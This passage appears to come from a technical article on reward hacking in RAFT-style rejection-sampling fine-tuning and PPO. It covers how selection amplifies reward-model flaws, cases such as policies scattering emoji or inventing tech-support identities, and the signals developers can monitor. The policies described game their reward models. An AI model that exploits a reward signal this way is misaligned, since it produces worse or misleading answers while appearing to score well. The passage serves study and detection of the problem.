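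This protects less against features that the policy can add to any response. Adding an emoji may not make a poor answer win, but a very good answer with an emoji beats the same answer without it. Sampling more candidates also makes it more likely that one wins because of a reward model error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models and found that selection increasingly favoured candidates with overestimated scores as the number of candidates grew. Those experiments did not include fine-tuning on the selected candidates.

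The calculation also assumes that the flaw is equally common for every prompt. If it occurs in 1% of the responses to a tenth of the prompts and never elsewhere, the average is still 0.1%. Exact copying would then spread the flaw to all responses to those prompts, and its overall share would stop at 10%. In a real network, the same weights produce the responses to all prompts, so the flaw could spread to other prompts too.

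Developers can slow or stop the spread of a flaw by changing the data or the reward model between rounds. If half of the fine-tuning examples are human-written and free of the flaw, each round with K = 32 multiplies a rare flaw's share by 16 instead of 32, and that share can't pass 50% as long as the policy copies the mixture. If a new reward model no longer favours the flaw, selection stops spreading it.

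A flaw can get worse even after it appears in every response, because the amount of it can still affect the ranking. If the reward model scores two emoji higher than one, the next rounds select for more emoji.

### Flaws that the policy never samples

RAFT can't exploit a reward model's error unless at least one candidate response triggers it. If one response in a million triggers the error, a round with 65,536 candidates has a 94% chance of containing no such response. The error then has no effect in that round, however large it is.

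If one example is sampled and selected, it makes up 1/2,048 of the filtered dataset, about 490 times the rate at which the policy produces such responses. If the fine-tuned policy reproduced that proportion exactly, the next round would contain about 32 examples. For very rare flaws, the start of exploitation therefore depends on chance, and two runs with the same settings can develop differently.

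Dong and colleagues found that higher sampling temperatures gave more diverse final policies. They caution that at temperatures above 1 their starting model may generate random, odd symbols that make training unstable. A high temperature can therefore produce more responses that the reward model scores wrongly, along with more good ones. Dong and colleagues advise developers to choose the temperature by inspecting the filtered dataset from the starting model.

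### The emoji and "#" case

In an earlier version of their language model experiment, Dong and colleagues used a reward model that mistakenly favoured responses containing emoji or the "#" sign. The policy's output distribution quickly collapsed, and the policy began to put emoji and "#" at random positions in its responses.

The random positions show that the policy had learned to add "#" and emojis because they raised the score wherever they appeared. A "#" can mark a heading or a hashtag, and an emoji can suit a friendly reply, so a policy that had learned to use them well would have put them in places like these.

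The problem was detectable because the filtered dataset's diversity metrics dropped quickly as the same symbols spread through the selected responses.

Dong and colleagues dealt with this reward hacking by adding a second filter after the ranking to clean or delete the affected samples before fine-tuning. This was easy because RAFT collects its training examples before it updates the policy, so developers can read and edit them.

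The account is only a few sentences long and contains no numbers. It omits how common the symbols were at the start, the round in which they took over, K, the temperature, and how far diversity fell. It also omits why the reward model favoured the symbols and how the policy's proxy reward and quality changed after the second filter. The case confirms that RAFT can spread a spurious feature quickly, but the amplification formula can't be tested without the symbols' frequency in each round.

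The second filter also left the reward model unchanged. A response with an emoji could still win its ranking in every later round, so the filter had to remain in place. If an average answer won because of an emoji, removing the emoji still leaves an average answer in the filtered dataset, while a better one from the same K candidates has already been discarded.

### Rejection sampling in Llama 2

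Meta used a method closely related to RAFT in 2023 to train the chat versions of its Llama 2 models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) call it rejection sampling fine-tuning in *LLAMA 2*. As in RAFT, they sampled K answers to each prompt from the most recent model and fine-tuned on the best one. They trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4 they used only rejection sampling. After that, they used rejection sampling and then applied PPO to the resulting model before sampling again.

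Touvron and colleagues generated samples only with their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the smaller models on its top-ranked samples, so those models could also have learned any spurious feature that had helped a sample rank first.

Through V3, each version learned only from samples of the version before it, which made V3 worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines in poems. Touvron and colleagues then added the top-performing samples from all earlier rounds. They report that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but they give no figures. They treat the setback as forgetting and do not link it to an error in the reward model. Adding older samples would do little to fix reward hacking, because the top performers from earlier rounds can include responses that the reward model overrated.

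Touvron and colleagues protected against reward hacking mainly by continuing to collect human comparisons. Annotators compared responses in weekly batches, eventually making more than a million comparisons. The researchers warn that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on responses from a policy whose outputs weren't in its training data, so they collected comparisons of the latest models' responses before each new round of tuning. This breaks the amplification formula's assumption that the same flaw wins every time, because once a flaw becomes common, annotators see it and can mark it down.

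They also looked for drift between the reward and human judgement. Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores agreed well with the ratings. To guard against Goodhart's law, Touvron and colleagues tracked a second, more general reward model trained on various public datasets. They write that they had "not yet observed any such divergence" and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it.

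This is encouraging, but the second reward model wasn't a fully independent check, because the main helpfulness and safety models were also trained partly on public comparisons and could share some of its errors. Llama 2-Chat's advantage over ChatGPT was larger when Meta's own reward models judged the responses than when GPT-4 did, although the latest version still won more than 60% of GPT-4's comparisons. Human raters compared the largest model with ChatGPT on a separate set of about 4,000 prompts. They preferred the Llama model in 36% of cases and called 31.5% a tie. The gap between Meta's reward models and GPT-4 could come from reward hacking, a general preference for Llama's style, or GPT-4's own biases.

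Touvron and colleagues didn't also run the process with a fixed reward model, so we can't tell from their results how much of the stability came from the fresh comparisons and how much from rejection sampling.

### Evidence from ReST and SuperHF

Two other methods from 2023 repeat the same cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning, and they differ in how they limit the policy's drift.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applies ReST to machine translation. In a Grow step, the policy translates each source sentence many times. Several Improve steps then fine-tune the policy on the translations whose reward exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with each step, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 and eventually to 0.99, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. ReST uses each set of samples several times, while RAFT draws new ones after every update.

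Filtering by a threshold is closer to global ranking than to local ranking, because the same cutoff applies to translations of every source sentence. An easy sentence may contribute many translations to the filtered dataset, while a hard one contributes none. If the reward model overrates translations of one kind of sentence, they can pass the threshold regardless of their quality.

Gulcehre and colleagues kept the original human translations in the training mixture to stop the policy from diverging, but only those that passed the threshold. On a German–English benchmark, the average reward on a scale of 0 to 100 rose from 70.9 for the supervised model to 77.8 after one Grow step with four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step with three Improve steps. Human raters judged ReST's translations better than a supervised baseline's, so the gains weren't purely an artefact of the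 reward model.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) uses a variant of ReST that leaves out the human-written answers and fine-tunes the original base model afresh in every round to limit drift and overfitting. Restarting from the base model discards side effects that would otherwise build up in the weights. It doesn't by itself stop a flaw from multiplying, because the latest policy still generates the new training data. If each new model copied its training data exactly, the amplification formula would be the same.

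*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) shows clearly how repeated selection can go wrong. The method samples a batch of responses, for example 16, takes one training step on the best one, and then samples again. The paper compares two runs that started from the pretrained LLaMA model and differed only in whether the loss included a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy reached the highest rewards but came to give very similar responses to different prompts. With a penalty coefficient of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the responses stayed about as varied as the original model's.

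Some of their policies learned stock phrases. The most common were apologies for refusing to answer, false claims to be from a large technology company's technical support team, and irrelevant platitudes at the end of every response. A reward model might reasonably give a high score to an apology or a friendly closing line in some conversations, but selection led these policies to use such phrases whatever the prompt.

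RAFT's optional penalty changes the ranking of responses, while SuperHF's adds the term $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ to the fine-tuning loss. With the two distributions in this order, the penalty is large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference model often gives. It is therefore well suited to preserving variety, but it does less to keep the policy away from responses that the reference model would almost never give.

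Training without a KL penalty doesn't always cause collapse. In Dong and colleagues' final experiments, RAFT used no KL term and, at a temperature of 1, the policy's text was slightly more varied than the starting model's on most measures. Several differences from Mukobi and colleagues' experiments could explain this. Dong and colleagues started with a policy that had already gone through SFT, used a different reward model, and updated the policy on 2,048 prompts at a time. They also measured the variety of words and word pairs across a whole test set, while Mukobi and colleagues compared pairs of responses. *ReST-RL* (2025) reported output diversity close to the base model's on programming tasks, with a method that combines ReST's selection with GRPO.

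Mukobi and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare eight models and computed Elo ratings from its choices. Applying SuperHF to the pretrained LLaMA model raised its reward but considerably lowered its Elo rating, which they interpret as a sign of possible overoptimization. When they applied SuperHF to a model that had first been instruction-tuned, a form of SFT, it achieved the highest rating of the eight. Starting from the instruction-tuned model also gave high rewards and varied responses over a wider range of KL coefficients.

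## Whether ranking protects against reward hacking

RAFT and similar methods have produced policies that scatter emoji or repeat stock phrases, so ranking doesn't prevent reward hacking. Dong and colleagues make a more limited case, that RAFT copes with a flawed reward model better than PPO does. They give four reasons:

- RAFT ignores the scale of the scores.
- RAFT ignores any amount that the reward model adds to every response to the same prompt.
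- RAFT tolerates random noise in the scores.
- Developers can inspect the filtered dataset before the policy trains on it.

### Scale and offset

In the example below, a reward model scores four answers to the same question. It overrates friendly answers, so a wrong answer gets the highest score.

| Answer | Gold reward | Score | Score × 10 | Score + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 2.0 | 1.9 | 19 | 6.9 |
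| Correct but brief | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Vague | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Wrong but friendly | 0.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 7.0 |

RAFT keeps the same answer whichever column of scores it uses. For any positive number $a$ and any offset $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt,

$$\arg\max_i \big[a\, r(x,y_i) + b(x)\big] = \arg\max_i r(x,y_i).$$

RAFT selects answers by their reward ranking, so changing the reward's scale or offset doesn't affect which answers it keeps. But ignoring scale and offset can't correct a wrong ranking. When the reward model ranks a wrong answer highest, RAFT keeps that answer every time.

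Rescaling the scores or adding a constant to them affects PPO. Suppose the value network predicts 1.3, the average of the original scores. The wrong answer, which scores 2.0, then has an advantage of 0.7. If the scores and the prediction are ten times as large, so is the advantage. An added constant matters until the value network learns to predict it. Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from every score to bring the starting policy's average close to 0, because this usually makes PPO more stable, though it makes no difference to RAFT.

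Some versions of RAFT are sensitive to the reward's scale or offset. Suppose developers use the optional KL deduction with $\beta = 0.1$, and the wrong answer has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, while the complete answer is as likely as before. The deduction lowers the wrong answer's score from 2.0 to 1.7, so the complete answer ranks higher, with 1.9. If the scores were ten times as large, the same deduction would leave the wrong answer ahead, at 19.7 against 19. The offset matters under global ranking.

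Ignoring the offset also has a drawback. RAFT keeps one response per prompt even if all K candidates are bad, because their order doesn't show whether the best one is worth imitating.

Dong and colleagues compared their reward model's predicted preferences with the labels in HH-RLHF and found that the model exaggerated score gaps. The labels agreed with the prediction less often than predicted when the predicted probability was high, and more often when it was low. For example, a gap of 3 points predicts agreement 95% of the time. If the labels agreed only 85% of the time, the right gap would be 1.7. The exaggerated gap would inflate the advantage in PPO, but it wouldn't change which response RAFT picks.

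Dong and colleagues didn't directly test the hypothesis that RAFT suffers less from such miscalibration. Better calibration also wouldn't necessarily reduce reward hacking. A developer can shrink exaggerated gaps between scores by dividing every score by the same number, but a friendly wrong answer that ranked first would still rank first.

### Small and large errors

The size of a reward model's error affects PPO's update, but the error affects RAFT only if it changes which answer scores highest. In the example, the wrong answer scored 0.1 points higher than the complete one. PPO would reinforce both almost equally, with advantages of 0.7 and 0.6, while RAFT discards the complete answer and fine-tunes on the wrong one. If the wrong answer had scored 1.8, RAFT would have discarded it, even though the reward model would still have overrated it by 1.8 points.

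How often a small error changes the winner depends on how much the candidates' scores vary. Suppose a rare flaw adds $\varepsilon$ points to a response's score, and the scores otherwise follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A flawed candidate wins if it outscores $K-1$ flawless ones. The flaw is then more common among the winners than among all candidates by a factor of

$$K \int \varphi\!\left(z - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) \Phi(z)^{K-1}\, dz,$$

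where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. The table gives this factor for a flaw worth 0.1 points when K is 32.

| Standard deviation of the candidates' scores | Factor per round |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 32 |

The top row is close to the starting conditions of Dong and colleagues' runs. At a temperature of 1, the best of 8 responses from their starting policy had an average reward of 2.48, and the best of 32 averaged 3.43. If rewards are normally distributed, these averages lie 1.42 and 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the difference of 0.95 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.5. With that much variation, a flaw that raised the reward by 0.1 points would hardly spread in the first round.

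Selection tends to make the candidates more alike. If the policy copied the winners exactly, one round with K = 32 would roughly halve the standard deviation of their rewards. As the real differences between candidates shrink, a small systematic error in the reward model, such as a slight preference for longer answers, can have more influence on which one is selected.

For comparison, in the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective with $\beta = 0.1$, a flaw that raises a response's score by 0.1 points multiplies that response's odds by 2.7 in total, however much the other scores vary. RAFT multiplies the odds again in every round, so a small error can eventually do more harm under RAFT than under PPO.

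RAFT amplifies very large errors less than the exact solution does, at least early on. An error of 10 points multiplies the odds of a flaw by $e^{100}$ in the exact solution, but one round of RAFT can multiply the flaw's frequency by at most K.

### Random noise

To test the claim about noise, Dong and colleagues ran RAFT with K = 32 and PPO on scores to which they had added random errors. They compared three kinds of noise:

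1. Every score received normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.
2. With a probability of 20%, a prompt received a bias of −0.75, −0.25, 0.5 or 1. All its responses got this bias, and each also got its own normal noise.
3. The same lottery applied to each response separately.

The second and third conditions imitate systems in which a classifier combines several reward models and sometimes makes a mistake. The two conditions were identical for PPO because it sampled only one response per prompt.

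Dong and colleagues then plotted the rewards with the noise removed. PPO learned much more slowly when trained with noise than without it, and lost some reward. When the noise included a bias, PPO also settled on a different policy. RAFT's curves stayed closer to the curve from its training without noise.

The shrinkage formula helps explain RAFT's result. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in the original scores and $\tau$ in the noise, the noisy scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$, and a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of the winner's lead is real. Multiplying the two shows that selection on noisy scores keeps

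$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

of the gain it would otherwise make. With $\sigma = 1.5$ and $\tau = 1$, that is 83%. The winners in the first round would average about 2.9 instead of 3.4, compared with about 0.4 for an ordinary response. Fine-tuning on them would still improve the policy a lot. If $\sigma$ later fell to 0.5, selection would keep only 45% of the gain, so the same noise would do more damage late in a run.

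Part of the difference between the algorithms may come from the set-up. RAFT chose among 32 responses to each prompt, while PPO had one. Dong and colleagues also ran this test without subtracting the baseline of 4.82, which usually makes PPO more stable. Across all responses, the biases average only 0.025 points and do not depend on a response's content, so they barely favor one policy over another. PPO more likely ended at a different point because its training was unstable.

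The experiment provides little evidence about reward hacking because this noise is random, so a policy can't learn to write responses that receive more favorable noise. Dong and colleagues also measured success by the reward model's own scores, so their results would not have shown whether a policy exploited that model's systematic errors.

Noise in the human labels is more dangerous than noise in the scores. Ranking tolerates scoring errors that change at random each time, but a reward model that has learned from a wrong label can repeat the mistake whenever it scores a similar response. Selection can pick up the mistake each time, so ranking doesn't protect against it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with openly available models, using Pythia models for the policy and the proxies. The researchers found overoptimization hard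 to observe with the limited best-of-n sampling they could run, so they added 25% noise to the labels to make it visible. The curves then followed a trend similar to the one in the original experiments.

### Reading the data before training

Dong and colleagues caught the emoji problem by monitoring the filtered dataset, which supports the claim about inspection. Developers using PPO can also save and read the sampled responses, but each response affects the update according to its advantage, so it's harder to see what the policy will learn from them.

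The benefit doesn't depend on ranking. ReST, which keeps every response above a fixed score, offers the same opportunity.

Inspection also catches only flaws that a reader can recognize. Emoji in random places are easy to spot, but a false claim in a fluent answer is much harder, especially for a reader who doesn't know the subject. The filtered dataset doesn't contain the losing candidates, so a reader who sees only the friendly wrong answer from the example can't tell that RAFT discarded a correct one.

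Separating collection from training also saves memory, which may matter more for reward hacking than ranking does. PPO usually needs four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. RAFT can load one at a time. Dong and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter reward model agreed with 81.73% of held-out labels, and their 3-billion-parameter model agreed with about 76%. PPO ran out of memory with the larger model on their eight GPUs, so they used the smaller one in the comparison, although RAFT could have run with the larger one. Larger reward models delayed overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so a developer with limited hardware might get more protection by using the memory RAFT saves for a better reward model.

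### Runs against weaker reward models

The noise test did not measure the reward model's systematic errors, so Dong and colleagues also ran both algorithms against weaker reward models. They trained one proxy from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and another from GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). Their usual 3-billion-parameter reward model, based on Open-LLaMA, supplied the gold reward. RAFT used K = 16 and a temperature of 1. The researchers rescaled the rewards before plotting them because the reward models had different scales.

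Both algorithms overoptimized. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising or fluctuated around a fixed level.

| Proxy | Peak rewards | Later gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | RAFT reached much higher proxy and gold peaks than PPO | Fell significantly under RAFT |
| GPT-Neo (1.3B) | RAFT reached slightly higher proxy and gold peaks | Overoptimization was much milder |

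With the weaker proxy, RAFT therefore improved the policy more than PPO did before the decline, but a developer would have had to stop training at the right moment to keep the full gain. Relying on ranking and continuing to train would have lost much of it. The milder decline with the stronger proxy fits Gao and colleagues' results for larger reward models.

Differences other than ranking may explain RAFT's higher peaks. To save memory, Dong and colleagues trained PPO with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights fixed, whereas RAFT changed all the weights. This may have let RAFT move the policy further, both towards better responses and towards responses that the reward model overrates. RAFT also used 16 sampled responses for each prompt, compared with one for PPO. A fairer test would train the same weights on the same number of sampled responses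 for both methods.

The model that supplied the gold reward also makes errors, and it may share some of them with the proxies. The 13-billion-parameter model would have been more accurate. All the runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter policy, so the results may not hold for other policies.

In a separate comparison of policies trained on the 3-billion-parameter reward model, seven people judged responses to 100 prompts without knowing which policy had written them. They preferred RAFT to PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. Against PPO with a coefficient of 0.05, RAFT won by 44 to 32, a margin that could easily arise by chance. These results suggest that RAFT's higher rewards weren't purely an artefact of the reward model, but they don't show how the policies would have fared with more training.

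Other work also shows that using only the order of responses isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. Best-of-n sampling also ranks responses, and it overoptimized the reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Raychev and colleagues used judges that only decide which of two stories is better. When they trained a policy with a reasoning judge, its rating by that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell. They caution that this divergence doesn't identify a mechanism or prove that people would have liked the stories less.

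### Results with checkable rewards

More recent comparisons of RAFT and PPO have used mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on problems from a set of about 860,000. In each iteration, RAFT and GRPO sampled four responses to each of 1,024 problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and RAFT trained only on the responses with the highest reward. They also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping to RAFT. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

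| Algorithm | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT can compete with more complex algorithms, but it doesn't do so reliably. RAFT came close to PPO, and RAFT++ came close to GRPO. In another comparison, Carrino and colleagues trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 school mathematics problems, and RAFT's average score over five English-language benchmarks was lower than GRPO's for all three. With the smallest model, RAFT averaged 8.7%, compared with 25.6% for GRPO and 19.8% before training.

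Neither comparison shows whether ranking protects against reward hacking. The reward comes from a program that checks answers, which rarely ranks a wrong answer above a right one, so either algorithm has few errors to exploit. The proxy reward and the gold reward are almost the same, at least for the final answer. RAFT's main weakness is that it fine-tunes on the top-ranked responses even when the ranking is wrong, and these experiments hardly test that.

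Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++, which learns only from correct answers, improved faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy also fell much faster. Its progress slowed noticeably after about 100 iterations, and GRPO eventually overtook it. They attribute this to reduced exploration and suggest that also learning from wrong answers helps keep the policy's responses varied. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy was more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training.

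With a learned reward, a loss of variety could either reduce or increase reward hacking. A policy that gives less varied responses is less likely to trigger new errors in the reward model. But if its candidates' scores are also closer together, a small error that the policy already triggers will decide the ranking more often.

Checkable rewards also let trainers leave out problems on which every response is wrong. Xiong and colleagues found that training on such problems considerably harmed a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and that much of GRPO's advantage over it came from effectively skipping them. With a learned reward, there is no equally simple way to identify these problems, because its scores aren't comparable across prompts.

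## Signals to track during a training run

Neither PPO nor RAFT prevents reward hacking, so developers have to look for it while the policy trains. They usually watch the proxy reward and the KL divergence, but *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on measurement failures in AI systems, points out that the reward can keep rising and the KL divergence can stay within its limit while quality declines. To see the decline, developers have to evaluate the policy in some other way, which they often do only at the final checkpoint or not at all.

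A better procedure combines cheap signals with occasional independent judgements of quality:

1. Before training, measure every signal on the reference model.
2. Log the cheap signals at every PPO update or RAFT round.
3. At fixed intervals, have an independent judge compare the policy's responses with the reference model's on a fixed set of prompts.
4. At the same intervals, read the responses with the highest rewards.
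5. Plot the proxy reward and the judge's results together, and look for the point where they separate.
6. Stop according to a rule written down before the run.

### Baselines

An average reward of 2 is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the reference model's average of 0.8 on the same prompts. Developers therefore hold out several hundred prompts from training, sample responses to them from the reference model, and record the rewards, lengths and variety of those responses. They should keep the sampling temperature the same throughout the run, since changing it alters most of the signals.

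Comparing the reward on training prompts and held-out prompts also shows whether the policy has overfitted to its training prompts. When Dong and colleagues ran RAFT at a temperature of 0.7, the reward was much lower on test prompts than on training prompts. But the same reward model scores both sets, so this comparison can't detect the reward model's errors.

It helps to record baselines separately for each kind of prompt, because a single average can hide differences between them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early policies that gave the same exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The paper's separate reward plots for harmful and ordinary requests show that the policy's rewards had reached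 the upper end of the range found in the human comparisons on harmful requests, but were still well inside it on ordinary ones.

The range of scores in the comparison data is a useful baseline, because the data provides little evidence about responses that score above that range. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of comparisons between responses from their early models, but on 67% of comparisons between responses from models trained with reinforcement learning. They attribute the drop to good responses being harder to tell apart.

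### Signals to log at every update

| Signal | Algorithm | What it measures | Pattern that suggests exploitation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of proxy rewards | Both | Average score and spread | A growing tail of very high scores | Real improvement also raises scores |
| KL from the reference model | Both | Total change in the policy | A sudden acceleration | Harmless changes count as much as harmful ones |
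| Response length | Both | Tokens per response | Growth or shrinkage in step with the reward | Better answers may need a different length |
| Perplexity of the policy's own responses | Both | How predictable its text is | A fall as responses become more alike | A policy that has learned to answer well is also more confident |
| Entropy | Mainly PPO | How widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens | A rapid fall | It falls in many healthy runs |
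| Value loss | PPO | Error in the value network's reward predictions | A spike after a stable period | It falls again once the network predicts the undeserved reward |
| Diversity of the filtered dataset | RAFT | Variety of words and phrases among the winners | A drop from one round to the next | Counts of words and phrases depend on length |
| Best-of-K reward minus mean reward | RAFT | Spread of scores among responses to the same prompt | A closing gap as the winners become alike | The gap can also close as the policy learns good answers |
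| Frequency of a feature among winners and among all candidates | RAFT | How strongly selection favours the feature | A high ratio for a feature that adds nothing | It covers only features that someone thought to count |

Zheng and colleagues compared good and bad PPO runs to find useful signals. In a run that collapsed into repetitive patterns, the average reward and the training loss showed no sign of the problem, but the distribution of rewards gradually developed a long tail. KL divergence, response length and perplexity also changed markedly when the reward and human evaluation disagreed. They found that such signals can quickly reveal a serious deviation, but that it's hard to tell which of two similar policies is better without asking a judge.

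Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Zheng and colleagues measured it on the policy's own responses, where it fell as the policy settled into fixed patterns. Dong and colleagues measured it on the responses annotators preferred in HH-RLHF, where it tends to rise as a policy moves away from that kind of response. A log that records only "perplexity" is ambiguous, because the warning sign is a fall in the first case and a rise in the second.

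Response length should be tracked for both increases and decreases. Increases are the usual problem, and Singhal and colleagues found that PPO lengthened answers relative to the SFT model even when they penalized length or strengthened the KL penalty. But in *Back to Basics* (2024), a Llama policy trained with PPO on HH-RLHF averaged only 16 tokens per response, compared with 104 for a policy trained with Direct Preference Optimization. An early change in length is weak evidence of a problem, since Zheng and colleagues saw similar early changes in length and perplexity under every method they tried, including those that later proved stable.

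Entropy and value loss also need careful interpretation. Entropy falls when a policy concentrates on a phrase that the reward model scores highly, but reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy anyway. A spike in value loss can mean that the policy has found a new source of reward. The loss returns to normal once the value network learns to predict that reward, even though the policy continues to exploit the reward model's error.

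### What KL can and cannot show

KL divergence reduces every change in the policy to one number. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that this number doesn't show the direction of the change. For example, a policy could reach a KL of 10 nats by moving towards clearer explanations or towards flattery.

The way developers run PPO can also hide a problem. Dong and colleagues used a software package that adjusts the KL coefficient during training. When such a controller holds the divergence near a target, the KL curve is flat by design. Developers should plot the coefficient as well, because a steady rise means that holding the divergence there takes an increasingly strong penalty. The KL estimate can also fail under some sampling settings. Dong and colleagues left the package's settings for PPO unchanged because the estimate seemed to break down with more complicated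 ones.

A fixed alarm level, such as a KL above 15 nats, is only a rule of thumb. The KL of a response is a sum over its tokens, so 15 nats averages 0.5 nats per token in a 30-token answer but only 0.03 in a 500-token answer. Some software reports the average per token instead of the sum, so a threshold for one doesn't apply to the other. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that the level at which quality falls also depends on the reward model and the algorithm. Zheng and colleagues improved their policy's responses considerably with a KL close to zero, while Bai and colleagues report that their runs typically stayed below 100 nats. A developer can set a more meaningful alarm level from the KL at which quality declined in an earlier run with the same prompts and a similar reward model.

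RAFT runs also need a KL log, even when developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward before ranking. *Back to Basics* compared RAFT with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, an algorithm that weights each response by how far its reward exceeds the average of the others. With two samples per prompt and a strong KL penalty, RAFT gained less reward and moved further from the reference model.

### Signals specific to RAFT

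RAFT produces a filtered dataset before each update, so developers can measure its properties before the policy trains on it. Dong and colleagues' emoji problem, for example, showed up as a rapid fall in the dataset's diversity.

The unselected candidates are as useful as the winners and worth saving, because comparing the two shows which features the reward model favours. Suppose a batch of 2,048 prompts with K = 32 yields 65,536 candidates, of which 66 (0.1%) contain an emoji. If 61 of the 2,048 winners (3%) contain one, selection has made emoji about 30 times as common, close to the maximum factor of 32, so the reward model strongly favours responses with emoji.

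A high ratio can be legitimate, since correct answers should also be more common among the winners. The comparison is most useful for features that shouldn't affect quality, such as stock phrases, formatting and symbols. For length, developers can compare averages instead of frequencies.

The gap between the best-of-K reward and the mean reward measures how much the candidates' rewards differ. With K = 32 and normally distributed rewards, a gap of 3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4, and a gap of 0.5 points to about 0.24. The narrower the gap, the more easily a small error in the reward model can change the ranking.

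The gap between the policy's reward and its best-of-K reward doesn't have to close in a successful run. In the run Dong and colleagues plot, with K = 8 and a temperature of 0.85, both rewards rose gradually. Rounds sampled at different temperatures are hard to compare. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the starting policy's best-of-8 reward from 2.48 to 3.41 without any training.

### An independent judge

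A run also needs a judge that doesn't supply the training reward, because none of the signals that take little compute measures quality. The judge can be a person, another language model or a second reward model. It compares the policy's responses with the reference model's responses to the same prompts. The policy's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the judge prefers the policy's response.

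The order of two responses can influence a language model that judges them, so Dong and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders. They counted a win for a policy if GPT-4 preferred its response both times, or preferred it once and called a tie once. If GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the order changed, they counted a tie.

The number of prompts determines how small a change in win rate the judge can detect. A win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 prompts, 5 with 400, and 3 with 1,000. A decline from 62% to 57% on 100 prompts could easily be noise.

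Standard benchmarks are easier to run. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) tested its policy on mathematics, programming and general knowledge benchmarks during PPO training, and treated a decline in any of them as a reason to stop. The final model's results hardly declined. Such tests can detect a loss of existing skills, but they don't show whether answers to open-ended questions are improving. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell while multiple-choice results stayed the same.

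### A second reward model trained on held-out comparisons

Bai and colleagues split their existing human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained policies with PPO against the first reward model and also scored the policies' responses with the second, which was not used in policy training. Both kinds of model came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

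The two reward models' scores agreed closely early in training, then separated, with the first model giving the higher average. In the run Bai and colleagues highlight, the scores separated after about 150,000 training samples. They interpret this as a sign that the policy had overoptimized against the first model. Larger reward models were more robust.

A simple model shows which errors this method can detect. Let $g$ be the quality of a response, $s$ the error that both reward models make, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the errors that each makes on its own:

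$$r_1 = g + s + e_1, \qquad r_2 = g + s + e_2, \qquad r_1 - r_2 = e_1 - e_2.$$

Training on $r_1$ can raise $g$, $s$ and $e_1$. The gap between the two scores grows only when $e_1$ rises faster than $e_2$, so a growing gap is good evidence of a problem. For example, if a few wrong labels in the first half made the first model overrate a phrase, the gap will grow as the policy exploits that error. But if annotators preferred long answers in both halves, both models will probably overrate length, and exploiting that preference will raise both scores equally. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' failures may be correlated, which makes a stable gap weak evidence of safety.

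The level of each reward model's scores is arbitrary, so developers should compare each reward model's gain since the start of training. They should also put the scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on the reference model's responses.

Splitting the data leaves fewer comparisons for training the model that supplies the reward. The loss may be modest, since cutting 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers the ceiling on improvement by about 3% according to Aouad and colleagues' formula. A second model with a different base and different data would share fewer errors with the first. Touvron and colleagues did something close to this with Llama 2.

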